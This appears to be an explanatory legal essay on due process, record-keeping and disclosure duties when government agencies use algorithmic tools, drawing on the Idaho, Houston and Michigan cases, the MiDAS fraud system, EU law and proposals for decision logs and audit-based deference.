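Suppose a state's software terminates 10,000 people's benefits in a year, and 8 percent of the terminations, or 800, are wrong. A caseworker could check every termination before it takes effect for $30 each, or $300,000 in total. If the checks catch three quarters of the errors, they prevent 600 wrongful terminations, at a cost of $500 for each one prevented.

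The $500 figure doesn't account for the fact that losing rent money is worse than losing a small supplement. It also leaves out the 200 errors the checks miss and any correct terminations that caseworkers wrongly reverse. Some of the 600 people would have won on appeal anyway, so the check only corrects their cases sooner. The figure also excludes the value of letting people answer an accusation, although courts treat fair treatment as one of the purposes of due process.

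It also assumes that the agency must check everyone. If half the errors came from 1,000 cases in which the software had estimated wages, checking only those cases would cost $30,000 and prevent 300 errors, or $100 per error prevented. But an agency can't do this calculation unless it knows how often its software is wrong, and Idaho had never found out.

### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the state limited spending on each of about 3,600 people. An assessor recorded the person's needs, such as help with dressing, and software turned the answers into a yearly budget. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87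 for her living situation, and made further adjustments. It then filled in the notice of her budget.

The Ninth Circuit held that the budget cuts participants had challenged deprived them of property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The state had argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. Its argument resembles the claim that a score is only a preliminary step, since a state official still had to approve each person's services. But those services had to fit within the budget.

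The formula was unreliable. The state started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 to build it. One of the bad records showed a budget of $24 million for a single person. State employees estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little. They knew it needed recalculating every year, but the state had not done so and had never checked how many people received too little. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, reviewers raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. That is probably higher than the error rate for all participants, because people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask.

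Judge Lynn Winmill held that the formula was unreliable enough to deprive people of property arbitrarily, and that the appeal process could not correct for this. Officials could raise a budget only for "health and safety," which no one had defined, and they did not explain refusals. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian. A program manager testified that she knew of nothing the state did to make sure people with no one to help them could appeal.

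Winmill ordered the state to produce four plans within 90 days: to improve the formula and test it regularly, to define "health and safety," to let participants use their assessment booklets as evidence, and to find a competent person to help each participant before confirming a cut. According to the ACLU of Idaho's case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state agreed in 2016 to develop a new system but still had no fair one in 2024, when the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

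### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS compared how much each teacher's students improved on tests with the statewide average. The score made up as much as half of a teacher's appraisal in the years covered by *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a 2017 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

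Texas law let a teacher facing dismissal bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses and present evidence. But SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. An expert for the teachers had much more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. Even when someone found a mistake, the district would not correct it promptly, because it would have to pay for a new analysis that might change every other teacher's score.

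Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over positive drug tests. They could question the laboratory's director but could not run their own tests, because the urine samples no longer existed. The appeals court held that due process entitled them to a chance to test the samples themselves. Smith concluded that teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores.

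The district replied that a score was only one factor for a hearing officer to consider. Smith pointed to the district's goal of removing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective by their scores, and wrote that "it beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard the scores. But the district removed only 20 to 25 percent of those teachers each year from 2011 to 2014, so a low score was not decisive for most of them.

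No one established how many scores were wrong, because no one outside SAS could check. Smith dismissed the claim that the scores were a bad measure of teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools." He allowed only the claim about procedure to go to trial, and the district settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of these scores while the teachers had no independent way to test or challenge them.

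### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for fraud. The software followed decision trees that people had designed. Until August 2015, the agency let it make fraud findings that no employee had reviewed.

One flaw in MiDAS was that it averaged income, a practice that also undermined Australia's Robodebt scheme. The dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* gives the example of a woman who collects benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS spread the $1,300 over the quarter's 13 weeks, so she seemed to have earned $100 a week while claiming benefits.

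MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire. According to the plaintiffs' account in the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the form asked whether she had intentionally given false information and offered explanations such as "I needed the money," but did not tell her why the agency was suspicious. If she did not answer within ten days, the software recorded a fraud finding. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. The penalty was four times the benefits in dispute, on top of repayment.

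The error rate most often quoted, 93 percent, comes from an early review of about 22,000 fraud findings. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers more findings and reports that the state reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 made by computer alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which an investigator took part. In most of the reversed cases, the state had overpaid the person, but the person had not intended to commit fraud.

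At an error rate of 85 percent, the $30 check in the earlier example would prevent wrongful findings for about $47 each. However, the 44 percent figure is a reason for caution about what such a check might achieve. Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the figures don't show how many mistakes they prevented, but the investigators clearly let many through. In an interim review of findings with staff involvement, income averaging was a factor in 72 percent of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

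Three sets of lawsuits had very different results, and one led to reforms at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency. Under a 2017 settlement, trained staff review every potential fraud case, and the agency sends findings by mail as well as email and delays collection during an appeal (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

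The *Cahoo* plaintiffs sought damages from officials, and in 2019 the Sixth Circuit allowed their due-process claim to proceed. It held that the right to a hearing before losing property was clearly established, even if a computer made the finding. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained in the appeal, and the evidence showed that the state had not cut off benefits any of them were receiving. It had refused them new benefits or taken wages or tax refunds, months or years after the finding, and they could have appealed in the meantime. The majority wrote that an internal fraud flag "did not deprive a claimant of property." It granted two supervisors qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

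The dissenting judge thought the deprivation happened when the agency issued its fraud determination. That view is more realistic for people who never received the notice. The determination became final unless they protested within 30 days, so the agency did not have to decide anything more before they owed the money.

Grant Bauserman and others sued Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency itself in state court. The agency had told Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. It later concluded that he had been eligible all along and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could recover damages from the state for violating its constitution. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third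 would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed damages, but would not have allowed them on these facts. The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement 15 months later, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone the agency had wrongly accused was eligible for the settlement.

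### What a notice must contain

In *K.W.*, the Ninth Circuit held that a notice must give people enough detail to "prepare a responsive defense." One form Idaho later proposed let an assessor tick a single box to indicate that she had "observed or verified" a change in someone's needs. If a relative told her that a man could now dress himself, she could tick the box without mentioning the relative, and the man would not know what to dispute. Winmill rejected the form and suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified," with a space to explain how the assessor had verified the change.

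Michigan's questionnaires had a more basic defect. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a federal trial judge in the Eastern District of Michigan found that they did not adequately tell people that the agency suspected them of fraud. The government must also make a reasonable effort to deliver a notice. When it learns that a letter came back undelivered, the Supreme Court has required it to take further reasonable steps before selling someone's house for unpaid taxes.

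Keller learned from her letter only that her income was too high. A useful notice would have included the income limit, the wages the agency counted, the employer and months they came from, the office that supplied them, and how to dispute them. She might have noticed at once that she had never worked for that employer. These details would have been easier to provide than an explanation of the model, and more useful to her. But if the caseworker refused her because of the score, the agency should tell her that too. Otherwise she might prepare to argue about her wages when the reason was a prediction.

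### When the hearing must reach the tool

Correct information helps little if nobody at the hearing can act on it. Idaho hearing officers could uphold a decision or send it back for reconsideration, but they could not change a budget. They also refused to admit the booklets in which assessors scored people's abilities, although a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill ordered access to the booklets but did not directly order the state to give hearing officers power over the budget.

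If the tool effectively decides, the hearing must let people challenge the tool's data, its calculation and whether the result answers the legal question. If the agency tries to avoid such challenges by insisting that an official decides, that official must actually consider the case. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over livestock agents' fees under a statute that required a full hearing, the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear." Assistants may sift the evidence, and presumably software may too, but the official still has to weigh it. Keller's agency would have trouble with either account, because her caseworker read only the suggested refusal and her appeal would also fail if the appeals unit had to accept the same wage records.

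An agency can partly escape the dilemma by putting its formula into a properly adopted regulation. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed the Social Security Administration to use a table that determined whether jobs existed for people with a given age, education, work experience and physical ability. Hearing judges did not have to reconsider that general question in every case, but claimants could still dispute the facts about themselves and argue that the table did not fit their circumstances. A fraud formula would be hard to justify this way, because whether someone meant to deceive the agency depends on facts about that person.

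Access to the formula may also depend on how much it affects the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score produced by a secret formula at sentencing, partly because the score did not determine the sentence. Smith cited the case in a footnote as an example of courts facing similar due-process questions, and described the score as a "non-determinative factor." An agency relying on *Loomis* would therefore need evidence that its officials depart from the tool's recommendations in practice.

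### Trade secrets

Companies argue that disclosure would let competitors copy their products. The publisher of Idaho's assessment booklet added that people might learn which answers produced a higher score. Winmill thought a protective order, which limits who may see or copy material, could prevent most of the harm, and that participants usually needed only the pages with their scores. In a later ruling on a different assessment tool, a magistrate judge called a complete ban on seeing its manual "antithetical to principles of due process," according to the ACLU of Idaho.

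Smith gave a simpler answer, that a company can keep its secrets, but if it will not reveal enough for a fair hearing, the government must stop using its product for that purpose. This answer is strong where an agency can choose another tool, but it does not fully address the worry about manipulation, which Engstrom and colleagues consider more serious in enforcement than in benefits. Someone facing a penalty could still see the data and reasoning in her own case without receiving the thresholds that would help others evade detection.

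### The European right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check indicated that the customer might not pay. The credit agency would not properly explain its assessment. The EU's highest court held that the GDPR entitles a person to learn, in understandable terms, how an automated decision used their data to produce the result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the outcome.

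If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot deny the explanation in every case involving trade secrets. This procedure resembles Winmill's protective order, but it can leave the affected person relying on the regulator's or court's judgment about what matters.

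*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) likewise suggests that people can sometimes challenge a decision without seeing inside the model. Keller's agency could tell her that it had counted $31,000 in wages and that her score would have fallen below 0.70 at $24,000. That explanation would reveal the mistake about her wages, but a similar one would not have helped a Houston teacher check whether SAS had calculated a score correctly.

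The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet* is tied to automated decisions, which since SCHUFA can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in one respect, because it covers decisions that people make based on output from many high-risk AI systems, including tools that assess eligibility for public benefits. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organization that made it to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An agency therefore could not refuse to explain just because an official had the final say. But the article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It also applies only to AI, so it probably would not cover decision trees like those in MiDAS, which follow rules written by people.

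American due process applies whether a formula, a trained model or an official acting alone makes the decision, and it can require a hearing as well as an explanation. But the person must first show that the government took away something the Constitution protects. The Austrian customer would have had no due process claim against a private phone company.

### The cost of hearings

The most serious practical objection is that detailed notices, representatives and hearings use money and staff time that an agency could spend on benefits. Some safeguards offset part of this expense. Winmill expected written standards to shorten hearings because both sides would know what evidence mattered. Testing a formula once can also prevent the same mistake in thousands of cases, whereas a hearing usually corrects only one. Few claimants could use a model's source code even if they had it.

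There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on hearings. The legal scholar Gilman argues that due process and other existing protections are inadequate against automated welfare-fraud systems. Michigan's figures support that view. The state reviewed 62,784 findings that people had not appealed, and about 70 percent were wrong.

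## What the agency must record and disclose

If Ruth Keller's case reaches a federal court, the judge will normally decide it from the agency's file, without hearing witnesses. What she can prove therefore depends largely on what the agency recorded about the software and what it has to hand over. One rule limits the agency to the reasons it gave when it acted, and another limits both sides to the material the agency had at the time.

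### Reasons given at the time

The first rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, a dispute over a company reorganization that reached the Supreme Court twice in the 1940s. A more recent case shows how strictly the Court applies it. In September 2017, Elaine Duke, the acting head of DHS, ended a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. The only reason she gave was that the program was illegal. After a judge found her explanation too thin, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a second memo in June 2018. Nielsen added that the program was legally doubtful even if it was not illegal, and that DHS preferred to decide cases one by one.

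In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court majority refused to consider reasons that DHS added after making its decision. DHS could explain its original reason more fully, or make a new decision for new reasons and follow the procedure for doing so. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule against later reasons was meant to restrain lawyers in court, not agency heads. Chief Justice Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker." He wrote that people need to know an agency's real grounds in time to respond to them, and that courts should not have to review reasons that keep changing.

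Software makes it easy to produce new reasons. Suppose the agency discovers during Keller's lawsuit that the wage records belong to someone else. It could run her file through a newer model, or ask a language model to write a fuller justification from the rest of her application. Either might produce a sensible reason, but it would not be the reason her caseworker refused her. The agency can still reopen the claim, check her pay slips and refuse her again for a better reason, so winning under this rule may get Keller only a second decision.

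### What belongs in the record

The second rule comes from a dispute over a highway through a Memphis park. The Secretary of Transportation had approved the route without written findings, and the lower courts relied on affidavits that officials had prepared for the lawsuit. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court held that these affidavits were not the "whole record" that the APA requires. It sent the case back for review of everything that was before the Secretary when he decided, and allowed the trial judge to question the officials if necessary. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a case about an application to open a bank, the Court likewise let officials add to the existing record only to explain the decision they had already made.

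None of these cases involved AI, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on which parts of a tool belong in the record. Lower courts generally include whatever the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. Under that standard, what belongs in the record in Keller's case depends on what she challenges.

| Material | Record of Keller's refusal | Record of the 0.70 cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Score, label and suggested refusal | Included, because the caseworker saw them | Sample outputs, if the program office studied them |
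| Wage records behind the score | Probably included, because the agency relied on them indirectly | Not included |
| Model version | Probably included, because no one can check the score without it | Included for the version the office was considering |
| Prompt, if a language model wrote the suggestion | Probably included, for the same reason | Included if the office approved it |
| Accuracy tests | Doubtful, unless someone consulted them about her claim | Included if the office had them |
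| Rejected drafts | Usually excluded | Usually excluded |

The accuracy tests matter most. If they showed that the database often attached wages to the wrong person, they would be Keller's best evidence. Her caseworker probably never saw them, so her lawyer would have to argue that the agency relied on them indirectly when it let caseworkers use the tool. If the agency never tested anything, the cut-off becomes easier to challenge, because nothing in the record supports the number.

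Courts presume that an agency has assembled its record properly, so a claimant needs specific grounds to believe something is missing. The claimants in the humanities grants case met that standard because the government's first 27 documents did not explain who had chosen the grants. But a benefits file with a signed refusal and a plausible reason looks complete even if it omits the algorithm's score.

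### Privilege for internal deliberation

Agencies can withhold documents that officials wrote while making up their minds. This privilege is meant to let officials speak frankly without fear of publicity. The D.C. Circuit held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that such documents are not part of the record, so an agency does not have to list them. Some trial courts in California do require a list.

The usual justification for the deliberative process privilege is that officials would be less candid if they feared embarrassment from disclosure. That justification is weak for a score generated by software, but stronger for a caseworker's notes on the score or her edits to a draft letter, which reveal her own thinking. A 2020 Second Circuit ruling under the Freedom of Information Act supports the distinction. EPA had withheld the core of a computer model that estimates how carmakers would meet emission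 standards, and the court held that the program was not deliberative because it did not reveal officials' policy judgments.

The Supreme Court's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) is more helpful to agencies. The Sierra Club requested draft biological opinions, the type of document at issue in *Bennett*. The Court held that the drafts were privileged, even though no further drafts followed, because the agencies had treated them as preliminary. But the privilege would not protect a "functionally final" decision that an agency had hidden in a draft.

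The dispute over privilege therefore resembles the dispute over finality. An agency that calls its scores preliminary may hope to avoid both judicial review and disclosure. Evidence that caseworkers treat the scores as settled weakens the agency's position on both, but a claimant may have trouble getting that evidence while the scores remain secret.

### A crash-risk model disclosed too late

Agencies must disclose more when a model supports a rule that requires public comment. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007), which concerned a statistical model, not AI. In 2005 the agency let long-haul truckers drive 11 hours a day, up from 10 under the pre-2003 rules, and restart their weekly limit after 34 hours off duty. It justified both changes by comparing their economic benefits with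 the cost of extra crashes, which it estimated with a model of driver fatigue.

The court had criticized an earlier version of the model for treating an hour of driving as no more tiring than an hour of rest. The agency then commissioned a study of more than 50,000 truck accidents. In that study, the driver was fatigued in 4.4 percent of fatal truck crashes in the tenth hour of driving, 9.6 percent in the eleventh, and 25 percent in the thirteenth hour or later.

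The agency fitted a smooth curve to those figures and used the curve in the model instead. It plotted the 25 percent figure at hour 17 rather than hour 13, which stretched the curve to the right and lowered its estimate for the eleventh hour. Between the tenth and eleventh hours, the risk more than doubled in the study but rose by only about 30 percent in the model. The agency then divided each hour's risk by the average for the first 11 hours, again without explaining why.

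The public learned of these steps only when the agency published the final rule. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that it could have challenged them if it had known. The agency replied that it had merely updated a known model. The court rejected this defense because no one could have predicted how the agency would make the update. Public Citizen also had to show that the secrecy had mattered, and it did so by presenting a credible criticism of the curve.

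The court also found the rule arbitrary because the agency had never explained its choice of hour 17. At oral argument, the agency's lawyer said it chose that hour because crashes after the twelfth hour happened, on average, after about 17 hours of driving. That may have been a good reason, but the court refused to consider it, citing *Chenery*, and struck down both changes without deciding whether the statistical method was sound. The D.C. Circuit later described the ruling as resting on "two technical shortcomings," and the agency eventually readopted the 11-hour limit.

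Keller could not rely on the first shortcoming if benefit programs are exempt from public comment, but the exemption would not affect the second. The D.C. Circuit wrote that an agency using a computer model must "explain the assumptions and methodology used in preparing the model." Keller's lawyer could therefore ask why the program office chose 0.70. An explanation that first appears in the government's brief would come too late.

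### Disclosure in the Netherlands and Spain

The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, imposed a broader duty in 2017. Environmental groups were challenging permits for livestock farms near protected nature areas. Officials had relied on AERIUS, a conventional, non-AI program that calculates how much nitrogen a farm deposits on sensitive habitats. The court warned that a partly automated decision can become a "black box" for the people it affects and leave them at a disadvantage in court. It required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and on its own initiative.

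Under the Dutch approach, objectors do not first have to guess what is wrong with a model. Public Citizen, by contrast, had to show what it would have said about the curve, and it could do so only because the agency had eventually published its method.

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that applies fixed rules to check whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a journalism and transparency foundation, believed BOSCO was turning away eligible people and asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court found that neither concern outweighed the public's interest in checking a program that determines access to a social benefit.

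Civio's case rested on the right to public information, so it did not need a final decision or an injured client. This route is useful to groups that suspect a tool is faulty but can't find a claimant willing to sue. Source code is most revealing for a program like BOSCO, because an expert can compare its rules with the regulations. A trained model's code reveals much less without the learned weights and the data. Neither kind of disclosure would have shown Keller that the agency had counted another woman's wages.

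### Written duties and what agencies have done

The U.S. Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to document the required safeguards for high-impact AI. Agencies were supposed to stop using tools that fell short unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memo's "principal basis" test resembles the finality question because both depend partly on how an output affects the eventual decision. An agency that has listed a tool as high-impact may therefore find it awkward to tell a judge that officials hardly rely on it.

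Public evidence of compliance is limited. Agencies classify their own tools, and the number they list as high-impact does not show how well they tested those tools.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied since 2020 and covers tools that assist an official as well as those that decide alone, so departments have much less reason to call a tool "merely advisory." A department must assess a system's likely impact and publish the results before using it. Systems with greater potential impact need outside review, and a person must make the final decision in the most serious cases. But departments decide whether the directive applies to them, and the immigration department decided that its spreadsheet tool, Chinook, was not covered. By 2025 departments had published only a few dozen assessments.

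The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including deciding who gets public benefits. A tool on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that turns scanned pay slips into text might qualify. A company that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the tool. A tool that profiles people never qualifies, so Keller's score would be high-risk however carefully caseworkers checked it.

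The Act requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation and automatic logs, and public bodies that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Those rules were due to apply to benefits tools from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027. Six months is also short for litigation, because Keller's agency appeal alone could take longer and the default deadline for suing a US agency is six years.

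### A log for one decision

Most of these duties concern the system as a whole. To review one refusal, a court also needs to know what happened in that case. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, which draws on English administrative law, recommend recording a model's inputs and outputs, the version used, the time, and what the software showed the official. They stress that the record should cover what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from the manual. A log for Keller's claim might look like this:

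| Entry | Keller's claim |
|---|---|
| Input | Application form; $31,000 in wages from the state labor office, matched by name and birth year |
| Version | Model 4.2, with the program office's cut-off of 0.70 |
| Output | Score of 0.81; "likely ineligible"; suggested refusal; draft letter |
| What the caseworker saw | Score, label and draft letter; wage records available but not opened |
| Caseworker's reasons | None entered |
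| Changes | None to the suggestion or the letter |
| Time | File opened at 2:14:05 p.m.; refusal approved at 2:14:47 p.m.; letter sent at 8:00 a.m. the next day |

This log shows that the caseworker spent 42 seconds on the claim and looked at no evidence. The first entry also shows the weak match that caused the mistake. The agency could not plausibly claim later that she had weighed the wage records herself.

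The software should fill in every entry except the reasons, which saves the caseworker time and prevents her from changing those entries afterward. She should write the reasons herself, because reasons supplied by the software would reveal nothing about her thinking. The agency should keep a working copy of each model version, because a version number is useless to an expert who can't run the model.

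Cobbe and colleagues warn that keeping everything can produce huge logs that bury the important facts and expose private information. Keller's log fits on a page, and the agency can store the model and its test results once instead of copying them into 200,000 files.

### When a complete record is empty or false

An agency could fill in every line of such a log without explaining its decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, November 2026) examines how much of this problem a computer can detect. Brandes, an independent researcher, calls a record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, including who decided, under which rule, on what evidence, and where an objection should go.

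Brandes wrote three fictional records, about a data label, the release of a photograph and a change to a clinical trial, and made 164 copies with one defect each. The basic check, which tests whether a record has the required structure, caught all 51 copies with a missing section but none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which every field that should answer the ten questions was blank. Three other checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, so this result is weak evidence of how well the checks would work on real records.

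Two other fictional records are more informative. In one, Brandes changed a split vote to a unanimous one, and the false record passed every check. In the other, a system applied a rule to a change made before a trial began, although the rule was for changes made after it began. That record also passed, but a careful reader could find the error because the record stated both the rule and the dates. Good records can let someone who was not there discover a wrong decision, even though they can't guarantee that decisions are correct.

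Brandes also looked at 25 explanations that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting posts or accounts. In 18, or 24 under a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in a required field for the facts. The sample is small and includes no government decisions, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked. Still, an agency that requires only a reason could easily end up with the same stock phrase, such as "income exceeds limit", in every file.

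The remedy for false records is to compare them with evidence the decision-maker did not write. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues altering or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterward. If Keller's caseworker had typed "reviewed wage records," the system's log would show that she never opened them.

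### Deference for agencies that test their tools

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the law professor Nicholas Caputo (2026) proposes that an agency relying on an AI system compile a dossier on the system's purpose, data, accuracy, monitoring, changes and contractors. The dossier would also cover whether officials can depart from the system's output and whether they do. It would be more detailed for a tool that recommends refusing disability benefits than for one that sorts mail. Caputo would make the dossier part of the official record and reward agencies for keeping it.

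The agency would have to give notice and an explanation when an update significantly changed results, reasoning or the groups affected. If the update changed the standard the agency applies in practice, the agency would have to amend its rule through the ordinary procedure. This would give Keller's agency a way to handle monthly retraining, which existing cases leave unresolved, but someone would still have to decide how large a change is significant.

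Courts would then presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, tested the system and obtained independent confirmation that it met audit standards. Caputo calls this "deference to audit." Judges are better at checking whether an agency followed a testing procedure than at evaluating a model. Challengers could still win by using the dossier to identify a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed.

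The presumption could hurt someone in Keller's position. If an audit finds that the database matches wages to the right person 98 percent of the time, that still means 4,000 bad matches in 200,000 claims, and hers is one of them. Deference makes more sense when a claimant challenges the whole model than when she disputes a fact about herself. The proposal also depends on auditors that mostly do not yet exist, and on audits becoming cheaper relative to the systems they examine. Caputo concedes that if audit costs rise in step with complexity, the dossier will become one more layer of paperwork.

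### Do better records invite lawsuits?

The most serious objection is that an agency may be safer from lawsuits if it writes less down. The Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, an essay about environmental and health rules, argues that administrative law can punish careful agencies. When an agency adopts a detailed procedure for building a model, opponents can sue over every departure from the procedure. If the model is incomprehensible, groups with little money can't afford to criticize it, so the agency faces fewer comments and lawsuits.

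Some of the cases fit this account. The companies that challenged EPA's listing of the Indianapolis site were able to overturn it because EPA had published its formula and data. Store owners flagged by the secret ALERT system have had much less success in challenging its thresholds.

Once a case reaches court, however, poor records usually hurt the agency, as the government found when it tried to defend the students' terminations with a few emails and a spreadsheet. The trucking case is a good test because the D.C. Circuit reviewed several parts of the same rule. The court struck down the provisions that depended on the unexplained curve but upheld the ones the drivers' association challenged, including a limit that ended each driving day 14 hours after it began, even if the driver had taken breaks. The agency had acknowledged that this limit might discourage naps and had explained why it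 thought the benefits were greater.

Before anyone sues, an agency has an incentive to keep a thin record, because it can prevent a challenge by hiding the grounds for one. Once someone sues, a thin record makes the agency more likely to lose. Benefits agencies face few lawsuits relative to the number of claims they decide, so preventing challenges may well matter more to them than winning them. Even a loss may do the agency little harm if the court only sends the case back for a better explanation.

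Caputo's presumption would help by rewarding agencies for good records, and courts could also penalize poor ones. If an agency can't reproduce the score it used or show what its official saw, a judge could treat the refusal as unsupported and require a fresh decision by someone who has not seen the score. This would be harsh if the refusal was correct and only the log was missing, so a court might do it only when the agency had no good excuse. The remedy would also help only people who know that software was involved, which Keller would not have learned from her refusal letter.
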